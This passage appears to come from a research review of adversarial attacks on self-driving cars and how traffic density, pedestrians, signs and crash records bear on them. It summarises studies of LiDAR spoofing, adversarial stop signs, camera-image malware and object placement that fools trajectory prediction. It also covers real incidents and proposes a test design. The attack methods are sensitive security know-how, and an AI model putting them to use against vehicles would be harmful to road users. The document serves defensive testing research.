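A generator can produce more crashes by letting its attackers drive in ways that real cars can't. In Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, a single hostile vehicle learns to hit the victim while the other vehicles react normally. One version earns rewards only for endangering the victim. The other also earns rewards for driving like the people in recordings of real traffic. Hao and colleagues compared them in 2,000 rounds of simulation, mainly on a model of a US highway:

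| | Danger only | Danger and human-like driving |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's acceleration (m/s²) | −6.7 to 10.6 | −4.9 to 6.3 |
| Attacker's steering (radians) | −3.4 to 3.2 | −1.6 to 1.6 |
| Collisions with the victim | 62.8% | 42.2% |
| Collisions with other vehicles | 9.1% | 5.8% |

Collisions with the victim fell by about a third when the attacker had an incentive to drive like a human. Collisions with other vehicles fell by a similar proportion, so there was roughly one for every seven collisions with the victim, with or without the incentive.

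Many of the additional crashes in the first version may have been physically impossible. An acceleration of 10.6 metres per second squared exceeds that of a falling object, and a steering value of 3.4 radians is more than half a turn. The second version was still far from ordinary driving, in which acceleration ranged from −3.1 to 2.1. It encouraged natural driving but set no hard limit on steering or acceleration, so the experiment does not show how many crashes would remain under such a limit.

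Wang and colleagues tested their attacks with and without hard limits. The attacks succeeded in 96.2% of scenes with no limits, 92.6% with traffic rules, 84.4% with physical limits and 92.4% with both. The last figure is puzzling. Adding traffic rules to physical limits should leave fewer paths to choose from, yet success rose by 8 percentage points, too large a rise to attribute to chance in several hundred scenes. It is therefore unclear how much the physical limits reduce the attacks' success.

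The headline figure of 92.6% matches the result for the version that used only traffic rules. That version had an acceleration violation rate of 89.8%, since a scene can obey every traffic rule and still require a car to do something it physically cannot. Adding physical limits reduced the rate to 13.0%.

### Which collisions a generator looks for

To examine the variety of crashes, Hao and colleagues also sorted them into ten types by the direction in which the vehicles meet, using their relative position, speed and steering. They call three of the types counter-intuitive: impacts from behind at extremely high speed, T-shaped collisions and rear-to-rear collisions. The attacker that learned only to cause danger produced some of these, while the human-like attacker produced none.

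However, whether a collision is natural depends on the road. A T-shaped collision is strange on a highway where all traffic travels in the same direction, but expected when a driver runs a red light at a crossroads. KG-ASG includes crossing conflicts among its collision types. Removing all T-shaped collisions from testing would exclude some of the most plausible attacks at junctions.

The ten types also describe only how two vehicles meet, so they do not cover the pedestrians, cyclists and road signs that ACERO's victim vehicles sometimes hit.

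Generators often treat a collision with a bystander as a mistake. Hao and colleagues' attacker loses a point for hitting any vehicle other than the victim, and Wang and colleagues count it as a fault when vehicles hit irrelevant objects. This makes sense for testing how the victim handles a particular threat, but it also teaches the generator to avoid some of the outcomes that matter most to other road users. A low number of bystander collisions in its output is therefore not evidence that bystanders would be safe in a real attack.

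### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An attacker who controls enough vehicles can box the victim in so that it crashes without making a mistake. The replayed victims are an extreme example, since up to 93.5% of them crashed in tests that involved no driving software.

A tester can respond by counting only crashes for which the victim was responsible. To judge responsibility, the tester needs a standard of proper driving, such as the RSS rules on safe distances and responses. KG-ASG's separation of roles identifies which attacker hit the victim, but not whether the victim should have prevented the crash.

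However, being responsible for a crash is different from being able to avoid it. A car that passes a parked van too fast may be to blame for hitting a pedestrian, even if braking could not have prevented the collision once she came into view. If another driver runs a red light and crashes with the victim, that driver is to blame, even if the victim had time to stop. A test that counts only crashes that are the victim's fault would leave out the second crash, although better software could have prevented it.

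Testing a better driver on similar scenes is another way to check whether crashes are avoidable. Liu and colleagues trained a victim on SCENGE's scenes from eight of the ten routes in each traffic situation, and it crashed in only 3.1% of the scenes from the other two routes. The original policies had crashed in 82.0% of their scenes. If the new scenes were as dangerous as those, most of the original policies' crashes must have been avoidable.

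But the paper does not make clear whether SCENGE generated all of the test scenes. The supporting vehicles also follow a script, so the victim may have learned to avoid them by arriving a little earlier or later. That would not work against vehicles that adjust to the victim's movements.

Mei and colleagues' attackers adjust their paths to the victim, and training the victim on attack scenes also reduced crashes. With two attackers, the crash rate was 45.1% for the victim trained on recorded traffic and 23.8% for the one trained on scenes with two attackers. This suggests that many of the crashes were avoidable, but it doesn't show whether the remaining ones were.

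Whether to count unavoidable crashes depends on the purpose of the test. A developer looking for software faults can reasonably exclude them, but someone estimating the harm attackers could do has to include them, because a crash that no software could have prevented can still injure people.

### A lone attacker among bystanders

A real attacker usually controls only one car and has to rely on luck for the positions of the others. Suppose each vehicle the attack needs is in the right place 30% of the time, independently of the others. Two such vehicles would then both be in place in 9% of encounters (about one in 11), and four in 0.8% (about one in 120). An attacker who is willing to wait could often count on finding two vehicles in the right places, but rarely four.

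Bystanders also behave differently from SCENGE's scripted vehicles. A driver who sees the victim being forced sideways may brake and open a gap, or swerve and cause a different collision. So the programs that direct traffic against the victim show what could happen when surrounding vehicles are unfavourably arranged, but not how often a lone attacker would encounter such traffic.

A single driver who chooses the moment and position well could still be almost as dangerous as a small group, at least against the simple policies that Mei and colleagues tested. In their tests, the first attacker did more damage than the second, and one attacker in the right position did better than five in random ones. It is unclear whether accomplices who only block the victim's way also add little, because neither SCENGE nor KG-ASG reports a collision rate without them.

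## Attacks on sensors where pedestrians, vehicles and signs are present

An attacker who falsifies the victim's sensor readings may not need to drive. The attack still depends on the victim's surroundings, because a false reading leads to a crash only if it changes the victim's speed or path when something is in the way.

### From a missed stop sign to a missed stop

Most studies of attacks on camera software measured how often the software failed to recognise an altered object in single images. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether such failures make a car break a traffic rule. (This Wang did not work on KG-ASG.) The team used the strongest published attacks designed to stop four object detectors from recognising a stop sign.

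Researchers printed full-size altered signs and filmed them from a real road at distances of 4 to 45 metres. For each of nine distance bands, they measured how often each detector recognised the sign. They fed these rates into a simulated car whose tracking, planning and control software resembled that of real driving systems. The car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

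The detectors missed the altered signs up to 71% of the time, averaged over all distances. The car never ran past the stop line, however, because at close range the detectors still recognised the sign often enough for the tracking software to register it before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one of the attacked detectors recognised the sign in 90% of images at 15 to 20 metres.

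The 71% also overstates the attack's effect. It is the unweighted average of one detector's miss rates across the nine distance bands, and that detector never recognised even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The same calculation gives 66% for the unaltered sign.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the distances at which the car has to decide whether to brake. Across the six reported combinations of detector and speed, the car ran past the stop line in 43 of 60 runs, up from none. The average miss rate rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, so where the misses occurred mattered more than how many there were.

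The older attacks' zero violation rate also depended on how hard the car braked. When the car braked gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, one older attack caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. When the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, the attack caused none. A planner that brakes gently because another vehicle is close behind might therefore be easier to attack, although the researchers did not test this.

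In tests of attacks that hide a pedestrian wearing a specially printed T-shirt from the camera software, an older attack caused collisions in 47% of runs and a redesigned one in 82%. The older attack caused far more collisions at higher speed, with 2 in 30 runs at 25 mph and 24 in 30 at 35 mph. Traffic that slows the attacked vehicle could therefore protect a pedestrian whom the software keeps missing.

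Wang and colleagues did not vary the surrounding traffic, so their results provide only indirect evidence of its effect. In the stop-sign tests, they counted a violation whenever the car crossed the line, whether or not anyone was on the road ahead.

Only a small part of the research still tests how attacks affect the whole vehicle. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for such studies, starting with 9,748 papers, keeping 1,125 after screening by publication venue, and ending with 21. JackZebra, which led a simulated car along wrong routes, is a more recent example.

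### Real vehicles that make a false reading believable

Some sensor attacks work only because a third party is present. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied LiDAR spoofing, in which a device sends laser pulses that the victim's LiDAR registers as reflections, so it records points where there is nothing.

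Combining LiDAR with a camera was a good defence when the false points appeared on their own. The camera detected no object there, and three of the four combined systems in this test generally reported fewer than 5% of the false objects. The fourth was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

The defence failed when the false points lined up with a real vehicle. A single camera image shows an object's direction but not its distance, so the camera image was consistent with a car in that direction while the LiDAR supplied the wrong distance. All eight perception systems that Hallyburton and colleagues tested were vulnerable, including Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

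The researchers simulated more than 75 million such attacks on recorded street scenes. With most of the systems, an attacker could use nearly every real vehicle between 15 and 60 metres away to create a false one. A single attempt would succeed less often, because the researchers counted a vehicle as usable if any of many variations of the attack worked.

The victim's software can also fail to detect the real vehicle at its true position. In one example, the software placed a car 7 metres behind where it actually was, although the false cluster had less than a tenth as many points as the real car. The victim can therefore hit the same vehicle whose presence made the attack believable.

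In one highway case study, the victim car followed another at the same speed, 25 metres per second. After one second of false readings, the tracking software registered the car ahead as pulling away, which would have made cruise control accelerate towards it. In another case study, two seconds of false readings made a stationary car at a junction appear to be about one second from hitting the victim.

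Both of these case studies test nothing beyond the tracking software. In a third, Apollo stopped in its lane because of a false object in front of a real car. The researchers altered recorded sensor data, computed Apollo's response and then replayed its commands in a simulator, so this test was not closed-loop either. In their physical demonstration, both the victim and the spoofing device were stationary. They had not shown that the device could keep aiming at a moving car.

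More traffic would give an attacker more real vehicles to line up false points with, especially in a queue. But a lorry could also block the laser's path to the victim's sensor. Hallyburton and colleagues did not vary the number of vehicles, so it is unknown which effect would be stronger.

Filtering out suspicious objects more strictly could endanger other road users. One proposed defence, when applied to the four combined systems, wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of real objects and still missed most of the attacks.

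### A parked car that seems about to pull out

An attacker can also use a parked car, which may belong to a stranger. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates an attack in which ordinary objects placed around a parked car cause the victim vehicle's LiDAR software to estimate the car's position and heading incorrectly. These errors make the prediction module predict a path for the car as if it were moving. If that path crosses the victim's, the victim may brake suddenly, accelerate or change lanes.

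A wrong prediction is not necessarily dangerous. In a trial with a test car, one random arrangement of objects produced a predicted path pointing away from the victim. A second arrangement, found by searching, caused sudden braking but stopped working when the victim approached faster. The researchers then developed a method that works at different speeds, and report a collision rate of up to 63% on recorded scenes and success with the test car.

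The parked car never moves, so these collisions appear to be overlaps between its predicted path and the victim's planned path. The danger comes from the victim's reaction, which can put vehicles behind it or in the next lane at risk. Lou and colleagues describe variations in the victim's speed and direction and in the placed objects, but not in the surrounding traffic.

A 2025 successor, *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* by Yu, Han and colleagues, has the same limitation. It used 50 recorded scenes but modelled only the parked car and the victim. Its attack produced overlapping paths in 64% of scenes, compared with 42% for the earlier method. Against a prediction model that neither attack was designed for, the rate was 26% for the new attack and 28% for the earlier one, a difference of one scene. The improvement may therefore depend on knowing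 the victim's software.

The two groups disagree about how precisely the victim has to follow the expected path. Lou and colleagues say their attack is robust to changes in the victim's direction. But when Yu and colleagues moved the victim 10 centimetres from the expected position, that earlier attack left the two paths 10.3 metres apart on average, compared with 8.9 metres without any attack. With Yu and colleagues' own method, the average stayed below 7.5 metres for shifts of up to a metre.

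Cars often move over slightly to pass a cyclist or a lorry. If Yu and colleagues are right, this movement could defeat the earlier attack but not the newer one.

### Hiding a pedestrian and hiding a vehicle

The type of road user can also affect whether an attack succeeds. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) gave simulated malware access to the camera images of a car running Apollo. The malware altered the images to hide one chosen road user from Apollo or to make that road user seem to enter or leave the car's lane.

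| False impression | Road user | Runs | Emergency braking | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Vehicle ahead | 101 | 53.5% | 31.7% |
| Disappears | Pedestrian crossing | 144 | 94.4% | 82.6% |
| Leaves the lane | Vehicle ahead | 185 | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Leaves the lane | Pedestrian crossing | 138 | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| Enters the lane | Parked vehicle | 148 | 94.6% | – |
| Enters the lane | Pedestrian in the parking lane | 135 | 78.5% | – |

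Jha and colleagues report that attacks caused accidents at rates of up to 84.1% for pedestrians and 31.7% for vehicles. Across all runs with the first two false impressions, the rates were 83% for pedestrians and 22% for vehicles.

The researchers attribute the difference to the LiDAR software, which recognised vehicles at distances where it did not yet recognise pedestrians. With less support from the LiDAR, the camera's view of a pedestrian was easier to override. To make a pedestrian disappear, the malware typically had to alter 14 consecutive images (about 0.9 seconds at 15 images per second), compared with 48 (3.2 seconds) for a vehicle.

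But the scenes also differed in closing speed. The victim travelled at 45 km/h in both, and the pedestrian crossed its path, while the other vehicle drove ahead of it at 25 km/h. The victim therefore approached the pedestrian more than twice as fast, which would make an accident more likely even if both were equally easy to hide. A stationary vehicle in the pedestrian's place would have made the comparison fairer.

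The accident rates also include near misses. The simulator stopped when the victim came within 4 metres of an obstacle, so Jha and colleagues counted an accident whenever the distance available to the victim exceeded its stopping distance by less than 4 metres.

Pedestrians were easier targets in some respects, but when the malware made a road user seem to enter the lane, Apollo braked hard more often for the parked vehicle than for the pedestrian. This difference is too large to attribute to chance. One possible reason is that Apollo had already slowed to 35 km/h when it detected the pedestrian, so it had less need to brake hard.

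The timing of the attack mattered even more than the type of road user. Accidents occurred in 29 of 568 runs when the malware made changes at random moments, compared with 299 accidents when it timed the same kinds of changes based on the road user's distance and movement. A false reading is usually harmless unless the road user is in a particular place.

Jha and colleagues did not test the timed attack in ordinary traffic. They used their only scene with several randomly moving vehicles to test random attacks, which caused emergency braking in 3 of 131 runs and no accidents. Their headline result, that the malware caused 33 times as much emergency braking as random attacks, therefore reflects differences between the scenes as well as better timing.

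### Ordinary objects beside the road

A car can also react badly to objects that its sensors report correctly. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for cases where harmless objects make planning software too cautious. The search found nine flaws in three planning programs from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

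One flaw was in how Apollo checked whether a lane was clear. It added a safety margin to each detected obstacle, including those beside the road, and compared the remaining lane width with the car's width. Objects outside an empty lane could therefore make Apollo treat it as blocked. In simulations and tests with recorded data from real vehicles, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles entirely off the road made the attacked car stop permanently on an empty road or at an empty junction.

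In another flaw, the victim gave up a necessary lane change because of a moving vehicle behind it whose driver did not intend to change lanes. An attacker could drive that vehicle, but so could anyone else, and in heavy traffic there is often a car behind. A missed lane change in such traffic is therefore poor evidence of an attack.

In UC Irvine's (2022) account of the research, co-author Qi Alfred Chen likewise says that a vehicle cannot tell whether someone left an object, such as a box, by accident or on purpose. He also warns that a sudden stop in a street or on a motorway exit could endanger other drivers and pedestrians. This is plausible, especially for vehicles close behind. But Wan and colleagues demonstrated permanent stops on empty roads, so their tests do not show how often such a stop would cause a collision.

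Similar behaviour has occurred in a commercial vehicle without any known attacker. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck for more than 10 minutes because of traffic cones that were not blocking its road, forcing other drivers to use the opposite lane. Remote operators tried to help twice but made the situation worse. The car's display suggested that it had detected its surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect a planning fault, although they found no official explanation.

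Street furniture can cause problems for autonomous driving systems even when its placement follows public guidelines. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TrashFuzz, a program that rearranges bins, benches, trees and similar objects in a simulator, searching for arrangements that follow these guidelines but make Apollo break traffic laws. (This Sun is a different person from the Sun of JackZebra.)

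Apollo broke 15 of the 24 traffic laws that Sun and colleagues could test. Mostly it hesitated or failed to move on, but with one arrangement of bins it mistook a red light for green. A law counted as broken if Apollo broke it in at least one arrangement that the program found, so the total doesn't measure how often an ordinary street would cause such an error.

Who is endangered by an attack depends on the error it causes. A needless stop mainly endangers vehicles behind the attacked vehicle, while a missed red light endangers vehicles and pedestrians crossing its path. A single measure of traffic density would not capture this difference, since a junction can have a long queue behind the attacked vehicle and nobody crossing, or many people crossing and no queue.

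### The three roles of a road sign

Road signs affect attacks partly because they are solid objects. They can block the victim vehicle's escape route, and the vehicle can hit them, as sometimes happened in ACERO.

An attacker who has to obey traffic law must follow signs and signals too, so a red light or stop sign between the two vehicles can separate the attacker from the victim. This happened in some of JackZebra's failed attempts at traffic lights. If an attack makes the victim ignore a stop sign, a law-abiding attacker behind the victim still has to stop. ACERO's tests added a sign to the fuller scenes but did not isolate its effect.

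Finally, an attacker can tamper with a sign. A passing lorry that hides the sign can prevent an attack meant to make the victim mistake one sign for another. But if the attacker wants the victim to miss a stop sign, the lorry achieves that by hiding it.

The measurements from the filmed signs can be used to estimate how long the view would have to be blocked. They extend to 45 metres from the sign, and at 30 mph the victim takes about 2.2 seconds to travel from there to its braking distance of about 15 metres. If a lorry hid an unaltered stop sign for that whole time, and the car had no map showing the sign, the car would detect it too late even without an attack.

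If the lorry hides the sign for less time, the result depends on the tracking software. The trackers in Wang and colleagues' tests registered an object after 3 or 4 consecutive detections and dropped it after 5 to 40 consecutive misses. At 20 images per second, these trackers would drop a hidden sign after 0.25 to 2 seconds. The same passing lorry could therefore make one car miss the sign and have no effect on another.

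## What records from public roads show

Public crash records rarely identify an attacker, whereas researchers who simulate an attack know which vehicle is attacking. Two searches on 4 December 2026 found no confirmed case of a driver deliberately making an automated car hit a third party. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because two searches can easily miss a case.

### A driver who braked on purpose

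The closest case found happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 30 January 2020. A car swerved in front of a Waymo vehicle on a 45 mph road and braked to a stop, and the Waymo rear-ended it. The Waymo's driver went to hospital with non-life-threatening injuries. Police told FOX 10 Phoenix that the other driver, a former Waymo vehicle operator, admitted to "brake-checking" the vehicle. He faced felony charges of aggravated assault and criminal damage, according to the Daily Herald's *Ex-Waymo driver accused of deliberately causing crash*.

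A human was driving the Waymo, so the crash does not show how the software would have reacted. The Waymo also hit the attacker rather than a third party.

Other road users are still relevant to the case, however. The man first told police that a pedestrian had run into the road, but videos showed that this was untrue, a police spokesman told The Daily Beast. That excuse might have been harder to disprove if the pavement had been busy. The driver of a second Waymo reported having to swerve out of the lane and brake several times to avoid a crash, according to PowerNation's *Man Gets Arrested After Brake-Checking Self-Driving Van, Crash*. The footage The Daily Beast viewed showed open roads, but a car in the next lane could have blocked such a swerve.

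### Crashes that drew in other people

Some accidents unfold like an attack involving a third party, although nobody seems to have intended them. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse, according to *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The preprint cites NHTSA's 2024 announcement of a consent order with Cruise, which came after the company failed to report the crash fully. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

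The human driver started this chain of events, but the Cruise car added to the harm after the first impact. A test that ends at or before first contact, as in the 2020 malware study, would miss that added harm.

Automated cars can also be the last ones hit in such a chain of collisions. On 18 January 2026, a car in Tempe ran a red light and hit a second car, and the impact pushed both into two Waymos, according to the preliminary police account that FOX 10 Phoenix reported. The second car's driver suffered life-threatening injuries, and the only passenger in the Waymos reported no injuries.

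In November 2022, an eight-car pile-up in a San Francisco tunnel left nine people with minor injuries, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. A Tesla driver alleged that the car's Full Self-Driving software, which a human has to supervise, was driving and braked unexpectedly, but this is not an official finding.

A federal crash report would not necessarily show what was controlling the car when it braked, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. Whether the driver or the system braked, the distances between the cars behind probably mattered too, as they do in the pile-up model.

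### Blocking, climbing and crowding

Most of the documented interference with robotaxis involves people on foot. On Saturday, 11 July 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo at a junction in East Hollywood and tore parts off it. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) gives the time as about 1:35 p.m. Drivers braked to avoid the stopped car and traffic came to a standstill, according to International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo, Halting Traffic*. The traffic did not prevent the attack, but bystanders filmed it and police came after someone reported a disturbance, so witnesses may have helped to end it.

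The San Francisco District Attorney's Office alleges that a man jumped onto a Waymo's bonnet on 4 July 2025 and put a traffic cone over its sensors, and that he damaged another Waymo's tyres and mirror later that month. If the first allegation is true, he carried out a sensor attack that required no knowledge of the car's software.

People reportedly set fire to several Waymos during protests in Los Angeles in 2025. Onlookers can unintentionally make such an attack easier, because a car that will not drive at people cannot leave a crowd, even if most of the crowd is only watching.

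The clearest example of vehicles blocking a driverless car involves police cars. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a motorway near San Francisco to clear debris. A Waymo tried to get past them, and officers used their cars to stop it, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that one patrol car swerved into the gap the Waymo was heading for. The Waymo then stayed back with the other cars.

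This incident shows how surrounding traffic can help someone block an automated car, although it was not an attack. The line of waiting vehicles probably left the Waymo few ways out, which made it easier for the officers to contain. An attacker might find the same manoeuvre harder on an empty motorway with several free lanes.

The incidents from 2026 came from a single news search, so they do not show how common interference is. News outlets are also more likely to report a man on a car roof than a driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi and leaves.

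### What automated cars collide with

Federal crash reports are a broader source. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Teoh and colleagues read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept 736 crashes on public roads. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported 159 of these to the police.

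The table groups their crash types by what the automated vehicle collided with:

| Collision partner | All 736 crashes | The 159 more serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Car, lorry or similar vehicle | 617 (84%) | 130 (82%) |
| Pedestrian | 39 (5%) | 6 (4%) |
| Cyclist | 20 (3%) | 5 (3%) |
| Scooter or similar device | 10 (1%) | 4 (3%) |
| Motorcyclist | 14 (2%) | 5 (3%) |
| Fixed object | 9 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
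| Other or unknown | 27 (4%) | 7 (4%) |

In ACERO's simulated attacks, 79% of collisions were with vehicles and 12% with pedestrians or cyclists. The similarity to the public-road records is probably a coincidence, because ACERO's attacked cars drove into things, whereas on real roads other vehicles usually drive into the automated car.

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) is an analysis by NHTSA staff of 1,493 crashes up to June 2025. Rear-end collisions made up 31% of the crashes involving light vehicles, and the automated car was hit from behind in 97% of those. Sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction made up another 21%, and the other vehicle hit the automated car in 94% of them. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes in which its driving system was engaged.

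Among the cars without a safety driver that were hit from behind, 78% had stopped and only 9% were slowing down, so it is hard to blame most rear-end crashes on sudden braking. But the 9% may be too low, because a car that braked suddenly and was hit just after it stopped could count as stopped.

Crashes involving three or more vehicles are rare in the reports but often serious. Teoh and colleagues found 24, including 20 of the 159 more serious crashes. The automated vehicle was not the striking vehicle in any of those 20, and they considered it a possible main contributor in only one. Other drivers seem to have started nearly all of the recorded chain collisions.

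Many of the people at risk are outside the automated car. Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of the more serious crashes, and 31 of those cars had no passengers. Only other road users could have been hurt in those 31 crashes, although 25 caused only property damage. A passenger can also endanger other road users. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, quotes two reports of a passenger opening a door into the path of a passing car.

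The crash reports and the simulations also concentrate on different situations. Turning across another vehicle's path accounts for 3% of the light-vehicle crashes in the NHTSA analysis, but two of the traffic-density experiments used that manoeuvre. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared federal reports from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes involving human-driven vehicles. The share of crashes involving such turns was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human-driven ones. A language model sorted the reports by crash type, and Jang could not directly check its accuracy for this type.

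Accidents in ordinary traffic happen wherever road users make mistakes, but an attacker can choose the situation in which the software is weakest. A low share of accidents during turns therefore does not mean that automated cars would withstand an attack during a turn.

### Crash rates per mile

The number of crashes says little about danger without the distance driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which allowed Teoh and colleagues to compare it with human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding motorways. These are the crashes per million miles that people reported to the police or, for Waymo, might have reported:

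| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 31 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 6 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 2 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 64 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes involving three or more vehicles was 72% lower, and its rate of running into the back of another vehicle was 91% lower. The rate at which others ran into the back of a Waymo was 40% lower, but there were only 13 such crashes, so chance could explain that difference.

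The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are even less certain because they include only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. Waymo's cyclist crash rate was 19% higher than human drivers', but the data are compatible with anything from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high.

A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) covers 56.7 million miles, and its comparisons for pedestrians and cyclists include only crashes with injuries. Waymo reports that the study found 92% fewer such crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than the human benchmarks. A later Waymo update puts the reductions at 93% and 84%. These comparisons and the one by Teoh and colleagues can both be right, because only some police-reported crashes involve injuries.

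These rates don't measure how crash risk changes with traffic density. San Francisco's crowded streets may not explain why Waymo had a smaller advantage there than in Phoenix, because the human rates for the two cities were measured differently. The San Francisco rate covers a region that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Arizona also requires drivers to report crashes with as little as 300 dollars of damage, compared with 1,000 dollars in California, which may inflate the human rate in Phoenix.

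Waymo (2023) lists traffic and pedestrian density among the conditions that matter when comparing automated systems. A search found no crash rates for automated cars broken down by density. Calculating them requires knowing how many miles the cars drove at each density and what the density was at the time of each crash, and mileage per city provides neither.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) took another approach, comparing 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones in similar conditions. According to Jang's summary of this peer-reviewed study, crashes were less likely with automation in most conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely during turns. The data cover both systems that drive alone and systems that a human supervises, so the result may not apply to robotaxis.

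### What the reports leave out

Comparing raw crash counts would make automated cars look worse than they are, because companies report crashes more fully than human drivers do. Until June 2025, companies operating highly automated cars had to report even minor contact, and Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the crashes they examined too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

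Federal records probably miss more crashes of Level 2 cars, which a human driver must supervise, than of robotaxis. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash if the car does not transmit data and the owner does not complain.

Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. In the crashes Jang used to check the language model, the coded points of impact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26. The model recognised only 7 of these from the written descriptions. Tow records can also mislead, because operators may tow a robotaxi that has only lost a sensor. Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was towed.

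Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats incident reports of this kind as useful for monitoring safety, but studies with mileage as stronger evidence for comparisons. NHTSA's overview of the published data mentions road surface, the object hit and police involvement, but not the number of vehicles nearby or whether another driver acted deliberately.

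A collision with a third vehicle can hide an attack from the records. For example, an attacker might brake hard in front of an automated car, which stops in time but is hit by the car behind it, while the attacker drives away undamaged. The report would list a rear-end collision with the following car, the most common type of crash in the data. The attacker would appear only if someone mentioned the braking in the written description.

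### Attacks that traffic prevented

If another car keeps an attacker from getting into position, there is no crash to report. Crash records therefore cannot measure how often traffic protects an automated car, even if every company reports every crash accurately.

Crash records can hide the effects of traffic on attacks. In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts on a quiet road and 100 on a busy one. Traffic blocks 20 attempts on the quiet road, and 8 of the other 80 end in a crash. On the busy road, traffic blocks 80 attempts, and 8 of the other 20 end in a crash. The busier traffic blocks four times as many attempts but makes each remaining attempt four times as likely to succeed. The records would show 8 crashes on each road, so traffic would seem to make no difference.

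The number of attempted attacks on real roads is also unknown. If the busy road had 16 crashes, attacks might succeed more often there, or more people might attempt them.

Recordings of near misses would reveal some of the failed attempts. In the Tempe case, the second Waymo avoided a crash, but its driver told police about the encounter. A robotaxi's cameras could record a similar encounter with nobody on board, but federal rules require companies to report crashes but not near misses. Even complete recordings would miss an attacker who gave up several cars back because there was no gap to move into.

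## How to vary traffic in tests

In a simulator, testers know about every attempted attack, so they can count the ones that traffic prevents, which is impossible from crash records alone. The result still depends on which traffic conditions they compare. Testing a hostile car on an otherwise empty road can be misleading, even if testers add one busy scene for comparison.

Testing on an empty road can overestimate attacks that traffic would block and underestimate those that work only when other vehicles leave the victim no room to maneuver. It also misses faults that occur only when a third road user is present, such as Autoware confusing the attacker's car with a stopped police car.

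Testers who use only one busy scene cannot detect an effect that rises and then falls as traffic increases. In the gap model, the attacker's chance is 11% at both 300 and about 1,450 vehicles an hour, so a tester who compared only those two flows would miss the peak between them.

### A crossed design

A crossed design combines every level of each factor with every level of the others. For traffic, a reasonable starting point would be:

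| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Background vehicles per kilometre of lane | 0, 10, 25 and 50 |
| Other third parties | None, a pedestrian, a cyclist, a road sign, all three |
| Weather | Dry, rain |

The four densities cover the peaks in both gap models, at about 10 and 43 vehicles per kilometre. With only three levels, the tester may miss a peak unless the middle level is near it. Speed has to fall as density rises, since 50 vehicles per kilometre at 72 km/h would mean one car passing every second. The tester should record the speed and repeat at least one density at two speeds, to separate the effects of spacing and speed.

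Adding the pedestrian, cyclist and sign one at a time shows which of them affects the attack. A further test with all three shows whether their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Tests should also vary the positions of traffic participants. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that looks for faults by repeatedly changing a driving scene. In one fault it found, Autoware hit a stationary obstacle while turning at a junction because it ignored the car's own width. This happened only when the obstacle stood within a 66-centimetre range, so a test that always placed it in the same spot would probably have missed the fault.

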